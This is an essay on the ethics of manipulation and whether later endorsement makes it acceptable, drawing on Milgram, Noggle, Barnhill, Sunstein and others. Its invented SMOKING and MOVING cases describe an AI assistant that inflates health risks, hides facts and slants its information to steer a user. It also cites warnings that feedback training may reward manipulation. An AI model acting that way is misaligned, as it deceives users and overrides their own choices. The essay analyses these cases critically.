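# Manipulation and later endorsement: when influence on people's choices is illegitimate, and what this means for AI

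## The question, the terms and three test cases

Manipulation is influence on a person's beliefs, feelings or choices that is neither honest persuasion by reasons nor coercion, and that people usually find objectionable. Guilt trips, emotional blackmail and exaggerated warnings are familiar examples. Philosophers disagree about its exact definition and about why it is wrong when it is wrong. Both questions become harder when the person influenced is later pleased. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class, which then opens new careers to her. Suppose the student later finds out what the teacher did and is glad. Did the teacher still manipulate her? If so, does her gladness make it acceptable?

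Such questions used to concern parents, doctors, advertisers and governments, and now arise for AI systems too. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence on AI risks, that hundreds of millions of people interact with AI-generated content every day. They also warn that current training methods, which use people's feedback on a system's answers, may reward the system for manipulating its users. A system trained this way could become good at producing approval, which is what the pleased student gives her teacher.

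Something close to the student's case happened in the obedience experiments that the Yale psychologist Stanley Milgram reported in 1963. Milgram told volunteers he was studying the effect of punishment on memory and asked them to give a "learner" electric shocks of increasing strength. The shocks were fake, and the learner was a collaborator who faked screams of pain. Two-thirds of the volunteers continued to the highest level, 450 volts. *New Insight on a Famous Study*, in The American Scholar, recounts that Milgram afterwards mailed 800 participants a questionnaire and a report explaining the deception and why he thought it necessary. Of those who replied, 44 per cent were "very glad" to have taken part. The Open University's course material reports that 84 per cent said they were glad and 1.3 per cent were very sorry.

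These answers are not enough to clear Milgram. The psychologist Alex Haslam and colleagues studied the replies in *'Happy to have been of service'* (2015) and traced the participants' happiness to the experimenter's ability to convince them that they were contributing to a progressive enterprise. The British Psychological Society adds that the surveys came well after the debriefing, which coloured the answers. Milgram had therefore both deceived the volunteers and given them the account of the experiment by which they judged it.

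### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

Rational persuasion means influencing someone by giving reasons and evidence that she can assess for herself. Coercion means getting someone to act by force or by a threat that leaves no reasonable alternative. In *Defining Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2025) gives the examples of a robber who says "your money or your life" and an employer who threatens to fire anyone unwilling to work on Saturdays. Coercion is usually blunt and open, as Sunstein notes, because a threat cannot work on someone who has not noticed it.

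Manipulation lies somewhere between the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a medical example from a 1986 book by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. A doctor wants a patient to take a drug that he needs. She makes clear that she will be upset if he refuses, and the patient, intimidated, takes the drug to stay on good terms with her. She has not convinced him that the drug is his best option, and he could have refused without overwhelming difficulty. Faden, Beauchamp and King count this as manipulation.

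Not all influence that falls between persuasion and coercion is manipulation. Someone who wears a good suit to a job interview hopes to make an impression, though the suit is very weak evidence of how they will look or behave on an ordinary day. The suit is not a reason to hire them, but few people would call wearing it manipulative.

A lie is a statement that the speaker does not believe and wants someone else to believe. Deception is broader and covers any way of intentionally causing a false belief. Sunstein's example is a seller who advertises an airline ticket at "just $199" without mentioning the fees that bring it to $299. The seller has said nothing false. How deception relates to manipulation is disputed, because many manipulators induce false beliefs but others, such as the doctor, do not need to. An adviser can mislead by selecting true statements, as the seller does, as well as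 by making false ones.

Writers on AI make the same distinctions in slightly different words. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on exposing manipulative tactics in language models, contrasts persuasion through reasons that a person can consciously evaluate with manipulation, which often works covertly. Bengio and colleagues describe manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. They describe rational persuasion as using honest and rational arguments so that people "authentically endorse their new beliefs". Some experts thus already use endorsement by the person influenced to help tell good influence from bad, though much depends on what "authentically" means. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

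### Which influences are manipulative, and when is manipulation wrong?

The Stanford entry separates two questions that people conflate in everyday talk. The identification question is which influences are manipulative, and the evaluation question is when and why manipulation is wrong.

Sunstein lists cases that show how hard it can be to identify manipulation. A beach hotel advertises rooms at $200 a night and leaves out $90 of compulsory fees. A father urges his adult child to visit, reminding the child of the years he spent as a parent and adding that he may not live much longer. A city makes clean energy the default and lets customers opt out if they want to save money. Reasonable people will classify these cases differently, and the classification also depends on which theory they use. Some theorists define manipulation as bypassing reason, some as trickery and some as pressure, while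 others deny that one definition can cover it.

Some writers, including Sunstein, think that calling an act "manipulative" describes it without condemning it. Sunstein thinks that manipulating a spouse to reduce a serious risk to her health could be good, for example. Others think that the word already condemns the act, as "cruel" does. Most philosophers avoid defining manipulation as wrong. Many prefer to say that it is a pro tanto wrong, meaning that it is wrong in one respect, though stronger reasons may still justify the act overall.

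The answers constrain each other. If manipulation included every influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and were always wrong, then nobody could legitimately influence anyone except by argument or, sometimes, by force, and the candidate in the good suit would be doing something wrong. Few people accept that, so we need either a narrower definition of manipulation or a milder condemnation of it.

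Someone might argue that the teacher never manipulated the glad student, since she approves, or that the teacher did manipulate her but her approval removes or outweighs the wrong. An argument for one of these claims need not support the other. Someone who thinks manipulation is wrong by definition has fewer options, because on that view an acceptable influence cannot have been manipulation.

### Being glad of the result and approving of the method

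This report uses the term "retrospective-endorsement test" for the proposal that an influence is acceptable if the person influenced approves of it afterwards. In 1972 the philosopher Gerald Dworkin offered a version of this idea when he described parents' paternalism towards their children as a "wager" that the children will one day recognise its wisdom. Richard Thaler and Sunstein set a related standard for nudges, which are changes in how options are presented that make one choice more likely without removing any. They say a nudge should leave people better off "as judged by themselves".

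A person may endorse the outcome of someone's influence or the process. In outcome endorsement, she is glad of the result that someone steered her towards. Process endorsement means that she approves of how someone influenced her. This requires her to know how the influence worked, since she can't approve of a method she hasn't discovered.

Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, discusses two cases in which someone can have one of these attitudes without the other. In the first, taken from the philosopher Donald VanDeVeer, a gang knocks a traveller out and keeps him from boarding a plane, which later explodes with everyone on board. The traveller is grateful to be alive, but he can still think that the gang wronged him, and he might demand compensation. In the second, a prankster throws someone's bag into a river, and neither of them knows that a poisonous scorpion has just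 crawled inside. The owner can be glad about the outcome and still want the prankster to pay for the soaked belongings.

Both cases rely on luck, which limits what they prove. The gang did not know about the explosion and the prankster did not know about the scorpion, whereas the teacher may have foreseen exactly the benefit that the student received. Someone could hold that gladness excuses a well-meant influence but not an assault that happened to help. The cases still show that being glad of a result is different from accepting what someone did to bring it about.

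Chwang uses the distinction to defend subsequent consent, which is consent given after the act it applies to. Critics often took it to be a kind of gratitude. Chwang argues that consent, whether given before or after the act, consists in not minding, which means that the person gives up her claim to complain or seek compensation. She can do that without wanting the act, just as a diner can agree to a friend's favourite restaurant while wishing for her own. By the same reasoning, subsequent consent is a little weaker than process endorsement, because a person can give up her complaint and still disapprove of how the other party behaved.

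Milgram's survey is harder to interpret in this light. His participants knew about the deception when they answered, so they could judge it. But they reported being glad to have taken part, which is outcome endorsement. One wrote that they disliked "the idea of giving the shocks" and had complete confidence in the instructor. This is closer to a judgment of the method, but it is about the shocks and the instructor and doesn't mention the deception.

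### SMOKING, MOVING and HONEST ADVICE

Real cases like Milgram's mix too many things at once, so the three cases below are simpler, invented ones. In each, an AI assistant influences the same user, who afterwards reads a full record of how it did so. Such a system could realistically change her mind. Bengio and colleagues summarise an experiment with 2,190 participants in which three rounds of conversation with an AI model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect persisted two months later.

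In SMOKING, the user has smoked for years and has always wanted to stop. When she asks about her health, the assistant tells her that her risk of a heart attack is several times higher than the evidence supports. It also hides facts that might discourage her, such as how many people who quit start again. She quits, and when she reads the record a year later, she is glad she no longer smokes. The assistant's method closely matches exaggerating the advantages of one option and understating its disadvantages, which the Stanford entry lists among the tactics people call manipulation. But her aim stayed the same throughout. She may be glad to have quit and still wish the assistant had told her the true risk, so the case includes outcome endorsement and leaves process endorsement open.

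In MOVING, the user has no settled wish to live abroad. Over several months the assistant shows her a slanted selection of true facts, with good news about a foreign city, bad news about her own, and almost nothing about what people lose when they emigrate. She moves. At home she cared most about her family and old friends, but in the new city she comes to care more about independence and novelty. Given those new values, she is glad she went, even after reading the record. But she would also have been glad if she had stayed, because her ties to family and friends would have deepened and she would have seen the idea of emigrating as a passing mood.

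MOVING is based on a worry that L. A. Paul and Sunstein raised about the "as judged by themselves" standard. Some choices lead to a transformative experience, which changes what a person values in ways she cannot fully foresee. If a nudge leads a person into such an experience, she may judge the nudge legitimate afterwards only because the experience changed her values. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has tried to address this worry with an alternative test.

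In HONEST ADVICE, the user asks whether to have an operation on her painful knee. The assistant sets out the evidence fairly. In this invented case, the operation helps most patients but leaves a few worse off, while exercise works more slowly and carries less risk. The assistant explains the uncertainties and does not push her either way. She follows the evidence and has the operation, but she is one of the few it leaves worse off, and she regrets the result.

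Regret does not prove manipulation. Nobody manipulated the patient, and a fair adviser can give good advice about a risky choice that still turns out badly. She might regret the outcome but endorse the process, saying that she would want the same kind of advice again. The case is consistent with the retrospective-endorsement test, under which later approval is enough to make an influence acceptable. A stronger test, under which an influence is acceptable *only* if the person is later glad of the outcome, would wrongly count the honest assistant's advice as unacceptable because the patient was unlucky.

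The words "exaggerates" and "hides" here describe what the assistant's output says and what it leaves out. The cases leave open whether a system without human intentions can, strictly speaking, manipulate anyone.

### Three positions

There are three main positions on such cases. On the first view, whether an influence is acceptable depends on its method, so a manipulative method counts against it whatever the person later thinks. On the second, an influence becomes acceptable if the person later endorses it. On the third, later endorsement makes an influence acceptable only under good conditions, for instance when the person knows how the influence worked and the influence did not itself produce her approval.

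## What makes an influence manipulative

People who think that the method decides whether an influence is acceptable have to say which methods are manipulative. Philosophers have proposed several definitions, and each fits some familiar cases better than others. The choice of definition can determine whether the teacher who influenced a student to take a class manipulated her. On some definitions, her being pleased with the result might show that the teacher didn't, while others allow that people can manipulate each other into things they are glad of.

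### Bypassing reason

One natural idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning instead of engaging it. The clearest example is subliminal advertising as popularly imagined. An advertiser flashes an instruction to drink Coke too briefly for viewers to notice, and they buy Coke without having thought about it. Real subliminal advertising almost certainly has nothing like this power, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but if it did, we would call it manipulation.

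Taken strictly, this definition covers too little, because someone who gives in to a guilt trip or believes an exaggerated sales pitch has still thought about what to do. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave a looser version, writing that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". But if every non-rational influence perverts a decision, his version covers too much. It would count as manipulative both the job candidate in the good suit and a health campaign that shows graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body. Such pictures need not be manipulative, even when they tell the viewer nothing new.

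A defender could reply that fitting emotions are part of reasoning well, so only unfitting ones pervert a decision. That may be true, but we would then need to know which emotions are fitting, and this is close to the question we started with.

### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum gave a more precise account in 2019, writing that "manipulation is hidden influence", meaning influence that the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. For instance, there is some evidence that more patients accept an operation when the doctor says that 90 per cent survive it than when she says that 10 per cent die. A patient who hears only the first figure may deliberate carefully without realising that the wording has influenced him. The account also fits gaslighting, in which a manipulator makes someone doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on his.

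Manipulation does not have to be hidden, as nagging and guilt trips show. In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill describes a father, Mike, who wants his daughter Janice to save her money instead of going on holiday to Brazil. Over a weekend he tells her repeatedly that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. Janice may know exactly what her father is doing, and how, and still give in.

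Some writers therefore say that the manipulator hides an intention rather than the influence itself. Mike does hide something, since his real objection is the cost. But a teenager who nags her parents for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor its purpose. Barnhill calls covertness a favourite technique of manipulators, because manipulation is more likely to succeed if its target doesn't notice it. Covertness therefore seems to be a common feature of manipulation rather than part of its definition.

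### Trickery

Trickery accounts extend the idea of deception beyond false beliefs. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) compares manipulation to adjusting a person's "psychological levers", which are her beliefs, desires and emotions. Each lever has an ideal setting. Her beliefs should be true, and she should attend to the ones that are relevant to her situation. Her desires should match what she believes she has most reason to do. Her emotions should suit the facts and draw her attention to what is important. Noggle argues that someone acts manipulatively when they try to move any of these levers away from its ideal setting.

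Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello* is a clear example of a manipulator. He wants Othello to believe that his wife, Desdemona, is unfaithful, so he makes insinuations, draws attention to a misplaced handkerchief and stokes Othello's jealousy until Othello murders her. Claudia Mills argued in 1995 that a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones, knowing that they are bad.

Noggle's version explains why the same technique can be manipulative in one setting and harmless in another. Barnhill imagines a house seller who bakes cookies before a viewing so that the smell will make buyers keener. A bakery that puts fresh cookies by an open window uses the same smell on passers-by. The smell is a fair reason to buy cookies but a poor reason to buy a house, so only the house seller manipulates anyone. (The example is also a problem for Mills, because the seller offers no reasons, good or bad.)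 Similarly, someone who describes starving children vividly, so that a listener will feel as sad as their suffering warrants, appeals to emotion without leading the listener astray. Noggle calls this "non-rational counselling".

Within this group, Noggle counts every lie as manipulation, but Barnhill does not. Todd's encyclopedia entry *Manipulation* (2013) discusses a case from the philosopher Joel Rudinow. A man at a fork in the road sends travellers to Minsk when they ask the way to Pinsk, perhaps because he earns a dollar for every car that ends up in Minsk. The travellers would feel duped, but they would hardly say that he had manipulated them. Rudinow explains this by saying that the man exploits a goal they already have and does not try to change it. Todd is not satisfied with this explanation, because the man could also change their plans by inventing an accident that has closed the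 road to Pinsk, and this seems no more manipulative. Todd suspects that manipulation requires some special knowledge of the target's situation or psychology.

The main counterexamples to trickery accounts are emotional blackmail, peer pressure and nagging, which need not deceive anyone. Noggle answers that in some of these cases the manipulator is still trying to induce a faulty assessment. In his example, Hansel and Gretel have agreed to take turns choosing a restaurant, and Hansel sulks when it is Gretel's turn because he wants her to give his preference more weight than their agreement allows. Noggle's answer works if Gretel comes to overrate Hansel's preference, but not if she knows it deserves no extra weight and gives in because she can't face an evening of sulking.

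### Pressure

Pressure accounts easily explain Gretel's case. They hold that manipulation puts more pressure on a person than persuasion does, but less than coercion. The manipulator attaches a bearable penalty to refusing. The best example is the intimidating doctor described by Faden, Beauchamp and King.

Iago manipulates Othello without putting any pressure on him, so not all manipulation is pressure. Most writers who discuss pressure accept this and claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation. Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure would cover most of the familiar cases, but it would not explain what the two have in common or why we use one word for both.

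### Mistakes and reasons

In *Manipulation* (2025), Noggle proposes that trickery and pressure both work by getting someone to make a mistake. Trickery gives her a faulty belief, emotion or other state of mind. Pressure gets her to act against her own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia or weakness of will. Suppose a boy's friends tease him to get him to smoke. He still thinks he should refuse, but he takes the cigarette because he can't bear the teasing any longer. His friends have led him into a mistake without deceiving him.

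But people who yield to pressure do not always make a mistake. The doctor's patient needs the drug, and he may reasonably think that staying on good terms with his doctor matters more than his reluctance to take it. If so, he has judged his situation correctly and acted on that judgement. Noggle would have to say either that the patient is weak-willed or that the doctor did not manipulate him, and neither is very convincing. Noggle's Stanford entry leaves open whether the claim about weakness of will can be defended.

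Massimo Renzo, also writing in 2025, holds that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. In his view, manipulators use a person's reasoning rather than bypass it. Iago's plan, for example, depends on Othello drawing conclusions from the handkerchief.

Renzo's difficulty is saying which reasons count. A woman in a burning building has reason to leave, but if she doesn't know about the fire, she may have every reason to stay, given what she believes. Moral reasons and reasons of self-interest can also conflict. We can't tell whether someone has interfered with her response to her reasons until we know which kind of reasons count.

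### A concept without a sharp boundary

Shlomo Cohen, in *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation* (2025), gives up the search for a strict definition. According to the Stanford entry, Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster concept, which means that cases resemble the clear examples more or less closely without all sharing one set of features. To see an influence as manipulation is to see it as operating a person like a mechanism. Several features encourage us to see it that way:

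- it exploits the target's psychological vulnerabilities;
- it is not transparent;
- it has effects that the target does not want;
- it departs from what people expect in the situation.

An influence can have more or fewer of these features, and many of them come in degrees.

Cohen can count both Iago and the nagging teenager as manipulators. But his concept also covers much that people would not ordinarily call manipulation, such as soothing someone's insecurities by non-rational means to make a conversation easier. It also gives limited guidance in disputed cases, because two people can agree about every feature of a case and still disagree about whether there are enough of them to make it manipulation.

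Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, think that we can live with this vagueness. They borrow a comparison from the philosopher Sophie Grace Chappell, who points out that geologists study mountains even though no exact definition of a mountain exists. They also argue that if no feature is common to all manipulation, no single moral reason can count against all of it. Someone who thinks that the method determines whether an influence is legitimate would then have to object to particular methods, such as deceiving people or playing on their fears, rather than to manipulation as such.

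### SMOKING under each account

Several of the definitions refer to what a manipulator intends or believes. The comparison is therefore easier for SMOKING if we imagine that a human adviser who knew the true figures sent the user the assistant's messages, including the inflated risk and the omissions.

| Account | Is SMOKING manipulation? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason (strict version) | No | She thinks about the risk before deciding, though with a false figure |
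| Hidden influence | Yes, unless she could easily have found out | She does not know that the adviser has inflated the figure |
| Trickery | Yes | The adviser gives her a false belief and withholds relevant facts |
| Pressure | Not on this ground | The adviser attaches no cost to refusing |
| Induced mistakes | Yes | She adopts a false belief, although quitting is no mistake |
| Interference with reasons | Yes | She does what she has reason to do, but partly for a wrong reason |
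| Cluster of features | Probably, to a high degree | The method is opaque and is not what people expect of health advice, but she welcomes the effect |

The adviser's influence could still be manipulative, even though it doesn't count as manipulation under either the strict bypassing account or the pressure account. The first excludes nearly everything that people call manipulation, and most defenders of the second accept that manipulation can also take forms other than pressure.

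People who separate manipulation from lying raise a more serious doubt. On Rudinow's explanation, the false figure would be ordinary deception because it exploits a goal the user already had. She wanted to stop smoking, just as Rudinow's travellers wanted to reach Pinsk. But the adviser also left out facts she would have wanted to weigh and made her more afraid than the evidence warranted, so someone who sets the lie aside still has these to consider.

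In SMOKING, too, the levers move in opposite directions. The user had long believed that she should stop but carried on smoking, so her desires already fell short of Noggle's ideal. The false figure made her beliefs worse and her desires better. Noggle's definition refers to beliefs, desires *or* emotions, so making any one of them worse is enough for manipulation. If the adviser had instead shown her vivid and accurate pictures of damaged arteries, he would have strengthened her desire to stop without giving her any false beliefs, and on Noggle's account he would have been counselling her. She might have quit and been glad in both versions, but the adviser would have manipulated her only in the one with the false figure.

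### Whose standard of a faulty reason?

Accounts that define manipulation by faulty beliefs, emotions or reasons need a standard for what is faulty. A false number is clearly faulty, but it is harder to say how afraid a smoker should be, or how much weight someone deciding whether to emigrate should give to her old friends.

Noggle considers an objective standard, the target's own standard and the influencer's standard, and chooses the influencer's. On this view, a person acts manipulatively if he tries to lead someone away from what he himself thinks is ideal for her. One reason is the parallel with lying, since someone who asserts what he believes to be false has lied even if it turns out to be true. The other is that a rule against manipulation is of little use if people cannot tell when they are breaking it, and an influencer knows his own view of what is true and appropriate better than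 anyone else's.

Noggle accepts an odd result of this choice. A sincere racist who stirs up racial fears can be condemned for his racism but not for manipulation, because he thinks the fears are warranted. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, extends the example to a racist school principal who speaks condescendingly to a student from an oppressed group, intending to frighten her and stop her from thinking clearly. Because he sincerely believes that fear and submission are ideal for her, he has not manipulated her by the influencer's standard. Werner also imagines Egon, a narcissist convinced that other people are in their ideal state when they serve his interests. By the same standard, Egon can never manipulate people, however much he deceives them for his own benefit.

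These are strong objections. Werner thinks the influencer must in some way put himself in the other person's place. Werner argues that Noggle cannot add a plausible version of this requirement without taking into account whether the influencer's beliefs about that person are sound.

The philosopher Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, under which both the principal and Egon are manipulators. But this standard can also count honest mistakes as manipulation. A doctor who relies on an outdated study and sincerely overstates a risk gives her patient a false belief. She counts as a manipulator unless the definition also requires some fault, such as an intention to mislead or, as Michael Klenk proposes, carelessness about the patient's reasons. Objective standards for emotions are also hard to find, since reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or only annoyance.

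The choice of standard hardly matters for SMOKING, because the figure is false, the adviser knows it is false, and the user presumably wants true beliefs about her health. The choice matters much more for MOVING, where every fact the assistant showed the user was true and the fault was in which facts it chose. A human adviser who sincerely thought that family ties count for little might regard what emigrants lose as irrelevant. By the influencer's standard, he would not be manipulating the user by leaving it out.

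Using the target's own standard raises a different problem in MOVING, because her values change. Before the move she would have thought the loss of family and friends highly relevant, and afterwards she may not. If her later values set the standard, her approval could retroactively turn the adviser's manipulation into honest counsel. It makes more sense to apply the standard she had when he influenced her.

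### Must manipulation go against someone's will or interests?

Most of the definitions above do not mention whether the target welcomes the result. Even if Janice were delighted with the money she saved by not going to Brazil, Mike would still have manipulated her. Some writers add a clause that appears to rule out such cases.

Under Robert Goodin's 1980 test, an interference is manipulative if it is deceptive and "contrary to the putative will" of the people subject to it, meaning what we would presume they want. Whitfield (2020), in *On the concept of political manipulation*, has a similar condition. The manipulator tries to get someone to want or do something other than what he believes she wills, and uses methods that obscure his intentions.

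How much Goodin's clause excludes depends on whether the person's will concerns the result or the interference. If it concerns the result, the definition doesn't cover SMOKING, because the user wanted to stop and the adviser knew it. The more literal reading of Goodin's words is that it concerns the interference. SMOKING then meets the definition, because people generally don't want their advisers to give them false figures, and the clause excludes very little beyond deception that people welcome, such as a magician's.

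Suppose that the adviser sends the same message, with the same inflated figure and hidden facts, to two smokers, only one of whom wants to stop. The first reading awkwardly implies that he manipulated only the smoker who does not want to stop, although he did the same thing to both. Someone could accept this and say that he merely deceived the smoker who wants to stop, but that would only rename what he did to her, and she could still complain about it.

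Even on the first reading, the clause does not cover the student or the user in MOVING, because it refers to what a person wants when someone influences her. The student presumably did not want to take the class, or the teacher would have had no need to manipulate her. The user in MOVING had no settled wish to live abroad. Both came to approve only later. A clause about the will can therefore exclude steering someone toward a result she already wants, but not toward one she will come to want. Her later approval may be evidence of an earlier wish, as when a former smoker says she had always meant to stop, but it cannot give her a wish she did not have at the time.

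Barnhill thinks Noggle's account is nearly right but too broad, so she adds a clause about interests. In one of her fictional examples, the political adviser Karl Rove tells President George W. Bush that approving torture and invading Iraq will look tough and help him get re-elected. Noggle's account would count this as manipulation, because Bush acts out of excessive self-interest and so falls short of an ideal that Rove himself recognises. Barnhill considers it advice. An obvious fix would be to require that manipulation also lead someone to act against her best interests.

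Barnhill rejects this repair because of a case in which a patient stubbornly refuses heart medicine that would greatly reduce his risk of a second heart attack. A nurse says flirtatiously, "You're not going to make me beg, are you?", and he smiles and takes it. He has acted in his own best interests, but Barnhill still thinks the nurse manipulated him. Readers who find the flirting too innocent can suppose instead that she made him feel guilty about something that was not his fault. The medicine would do him just as much good, and it would be harder to deny that she had manipulated him.

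Barnhill next considers making an exception for any influence that serves a person's self-interest. She doubts this too, because Rove might stir up in Bush a barely controllable malice toward a rival. The malice might help Bush win the election, but acting out of control isn't usually good for people. Under her final definition, a manipulator makes someone fall short of ideals "in ways typically not in her self-interest", or in ways unlikely to serve it in the present context.

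The word "typically" in Barnhill's clause allows for manipulation that benefits its target. The clause concerns the way a person falls short, and a way of deciding that usually serves people badly, such as letting a nurse's flirting settle a medical decision, can turn out well on a particular occasion. The clause therefore excludes much less than it first seems to. An influence can be manipulative even if the person benefits from it and endorses the result.

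Her clause is hard to apply to SMOKING, though, because we can describe how the user falls short in two ways. The user acts on a false belief about her own health, which typically harms people. She also acts on an exaggerated fear of cigarettes, which typically does smokers good. Both descriptions are accurate, but the clause gives a different answer for each, so the definition needs a rule for choosing between them.

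None of this lets us infer from the student's gladness that her teacher did not manipulate her. That inference would require a definition that made manipulation depend on what the target thinks afterwards. People could then not know whether they were manipulating someone until she had made up her mind, and the answer might change whenever she changed it. This would defeat Noggle's aim of giving people a rule they can follow when they act. Someone who thinks that later endorsement matters would do better to grant that the teacher manipulated the student and argue that her endorsement makes the manipulation acceptable.

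## Whether manipulation for a person's own good is wrong

Suppose the teacher did manipulate the student, and the class helped her and did her no harm. Anyone who thinks her later approval makes the manipulation acceptable has to explain why it was unacceptable to begin with. The answer isn't obvious, because the most familiar complaint about manipulators is that they hurt people, and the student wasn't hurt.

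### Why harm is not enough

Manipulation often hurts people. It can lead to abuse within a relationship or trap someone in an exploitative contract, and such harms make it worse. But most people also object to manipulation that helps its target, which suggests that harm to the target is not all that is wrong with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that showing that a nudge benefits people does not settle whether it wrongfully manipulates them.

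Sunstein's *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two grounds for thinking manipulation wrong. One is that it insults people's dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. The other is that it replaces the choices of people who probably know their own lives best with the choices of outsiders who probably lack important information. This second ground, which concerns welfare, supports a general rule against manipulating people for their own good, since manipulation may tend to do harm even when the manipulator means well. But the adviser in SMOKING knew that the user wanted to stop and that stopping would be good for her, so if he wronged her, it was not by misjudging her interests.

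*On Leaving Well Enough Alone* denies that people can benefit from manipulation they do not want. Its main example is the heroine of the film *Amélie*, who secretly tries to make people happy. She convinces a widow, for instance, that the husband who abandoned her had wanted to reconcile before he died. According to the essay's "veto power view", goods such as love and pleasure are in a person's interests only if she is willing to have them. She may be unwilling to receive even a good she is looking for if it comes through manipulation, so Amélie may not have benefited the widow.

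This view is more plausible for matchmaking than for medicine. The user in SMOKING would presumably have refused to let anyone frighten her with a false figure, so the view implies that her better health does not benefit her. It is more natural to say that she is better off but still has something to complain about.

### Autonomy and the Tonya case

Many people think manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy, which is roughly a person's ability to run her life by her own decisions. This would explain why manipulation can be wrong even when it benefits someone, since you can help a person while taking a decision away from her. Medical ethicists rely on a similar idea when they say a patient's consent is invalid if someone manipulated her into giving it.

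The Stanford entry tests the idea on the case of Tonya, who has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner but now feels tempted to go back. Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. The entry does not specify the tactic, but in a similar case in Aeon's *How to tell the difference between persuasion and manipulation* (2018), Amy's friends use Iago's methods to convince her, falsely, that her abusive ex-partner was also unfaithful.

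Irving seems to have supported Tonya's autonomy by helping her carry out her own decision, and he may well have done the right thing on balance. But an honest way of helping her would have been better, which suggests that his tactic was still pro tanto wrong. That wrongness is hard to explain if manipulation is wrong only when it undermines autonomy.

A defender of the autonomy account could deny that Irving did anything even slightly wrong, but would then have to explain why an honest method would have been better. Or she could say that Irving briefly undermined Tonya's autonomy but increased it overall. The brief loss would make his tactic pro tanto wrong, and the overall gain would justify it. This second reply is more promising, though it will not satisfy people who think we may never undermine someone's autonomy now to increase it later.

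It also assumes that Irving interfered with something worth protecting. If Tonya's temptation is only a moment of weakness, she is hardly governing herself, and Irving has little autonomy to undermine. But she might be reconsidering her decision because of something new, and Irving may not be able to tell the difference.

### Buss's two arguments

In 2005 the philosopher Sarah Buss argued that the duty not to manipulate or deceive people has relatively little to do with autonomy. Her first argument is that manipulators leave their targets able to choose. Martin and Strudler (2012), in *Much Ado About Truth*, set out the version of this argument that concerns deception. A person acts autonomously as long as she chooses what seems justified to her in her situation. Someone who has been deceived can still do that, so deception leaves her autonomy intact and must be wrong for some other reason.

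Two cases in Renzo (2021), *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm*, support this point. In the first, Al dislikes Clint and gives Bianca overwhelming but false evidence that Clint is about to set off a bomb. In the second, an optical illusion gives her the false evidence. In both cases, Bianca considers the evidence and reasonably concludes that she must kill Clint to save many innocent people. If the decision is her own when an illusion misleads her, it seems to be no less her own when Al does.

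Martin and Strudler reply that a deep enough factual error does reduce autonomy, unless the person is at fault for it or is knowingly taking a reasonable gamble. Columbus's choice to sail for India was autonomous because he knew he might not find it. In Kierkegaard's *Diary of the Seducer*, by contrast, Johannes makes Cordelia believe that he loves her, then abandons her once she has fallen in love with him. Her error reduces her autonomy because she thinks her choice expresses her deepest values, when only a very different man could have fulfilled them.

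Martin and Strudler accept that an accident could cause an equally deep error, so the depth of the error does not show what is special about deceivers. They therefore add that Johannes betrayed Cordelia's trust, which an optical illusion cannot do. Because she trusted him, she accepted what he said without checking it, and so left part of her decision to him.

Renzo instead concedes that Bianca's choice is equally her own in both cases. He argues that Al still wrongs her by deliberately preventing her from responding to her reasons as she should, and that Al owes her a remedy. Similarly, someone who manipulates a customer into buying a needlessly expensive insurance policy owes her the extra money she spent. If Renzo is right, a manipulator can wrong someone without making her less autonomous. But manipulation that helps its target may leave her with no loss to make up for, so we still need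 to know why it wrongs her.

Buss's second argument is that an autonomous person would not reject all manipulation. She thinks manipulation and deception are often harmless and even valuable, especially in romance. Martin and Strudler give a simpler example of harmless deception. A soldier coming home from Iraq asks a friend to get her husband to the airport without telling him why. The friend makes up a story, and the husband is delighted to find his wife there. *The Value of Manipulation in Trust Relationships* (2025) also supports Buss's view, arguing that consenting to manipulation by a trusted person is not in itself a sign of weak autonomy.

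These examples show only that a sensible person would accept some manipulation. The husband who enjoyed his surprise at the airport would not want his surgeon to make up stories. A defender of the autonomy account can therefore say that manipulation is wrong only when an autonomous person would object to it.

### Using reasons as levers

Other philosophers start from Immanuel Kant's principle that we must not treat people merely as means. In Claudia Mills's version, a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers" rather than as justifications, and will use a bad reason if it works better than a good one. This explains why good intentions are not enough, because someone can manipulate a person this way for that person's own benefit.

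The Stanford entry warns against following Kant too closely, because his idea of a rational agent was so intellectual that it might rule out every appeal to emotion. A Kantian can avoid this by allowing emotional appeals that help someone appreciate her real reasons. For example, if Irving reminded Tonya how frightened she used to be when her partner came home, he would be moving her with a good reason.

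Renzo developed the Kantian account in a 2025 paper, arguing that a manipulator uses another person's reasoning for his own ends. This is clearly true of Iago, but Irving seems to be serving Tonya's ends. Renzo answers that a well-meaning manipulator still imposes an end, in this case that Tonya achieve her goal. Irving does not treat her as free to choose whether or how to pursue it.

An honest friend would also want Tonya to keep her resolve, so the goal itself can't be wrong. The wrong must lie in how Irving imposes it. An honest friend would give Tonya true reasons and accept that she may still disagree, whereas Irving distorts what she bases her decision on so that she won't disagree. But if Tonya had asked Irving beforehand to use any trick he liked to keep her from going back, it would be odd to accuse him of imposing anything. This suggests that Renzo's argument applies best to people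 who share the manipulator's goal but never agreed to his method.

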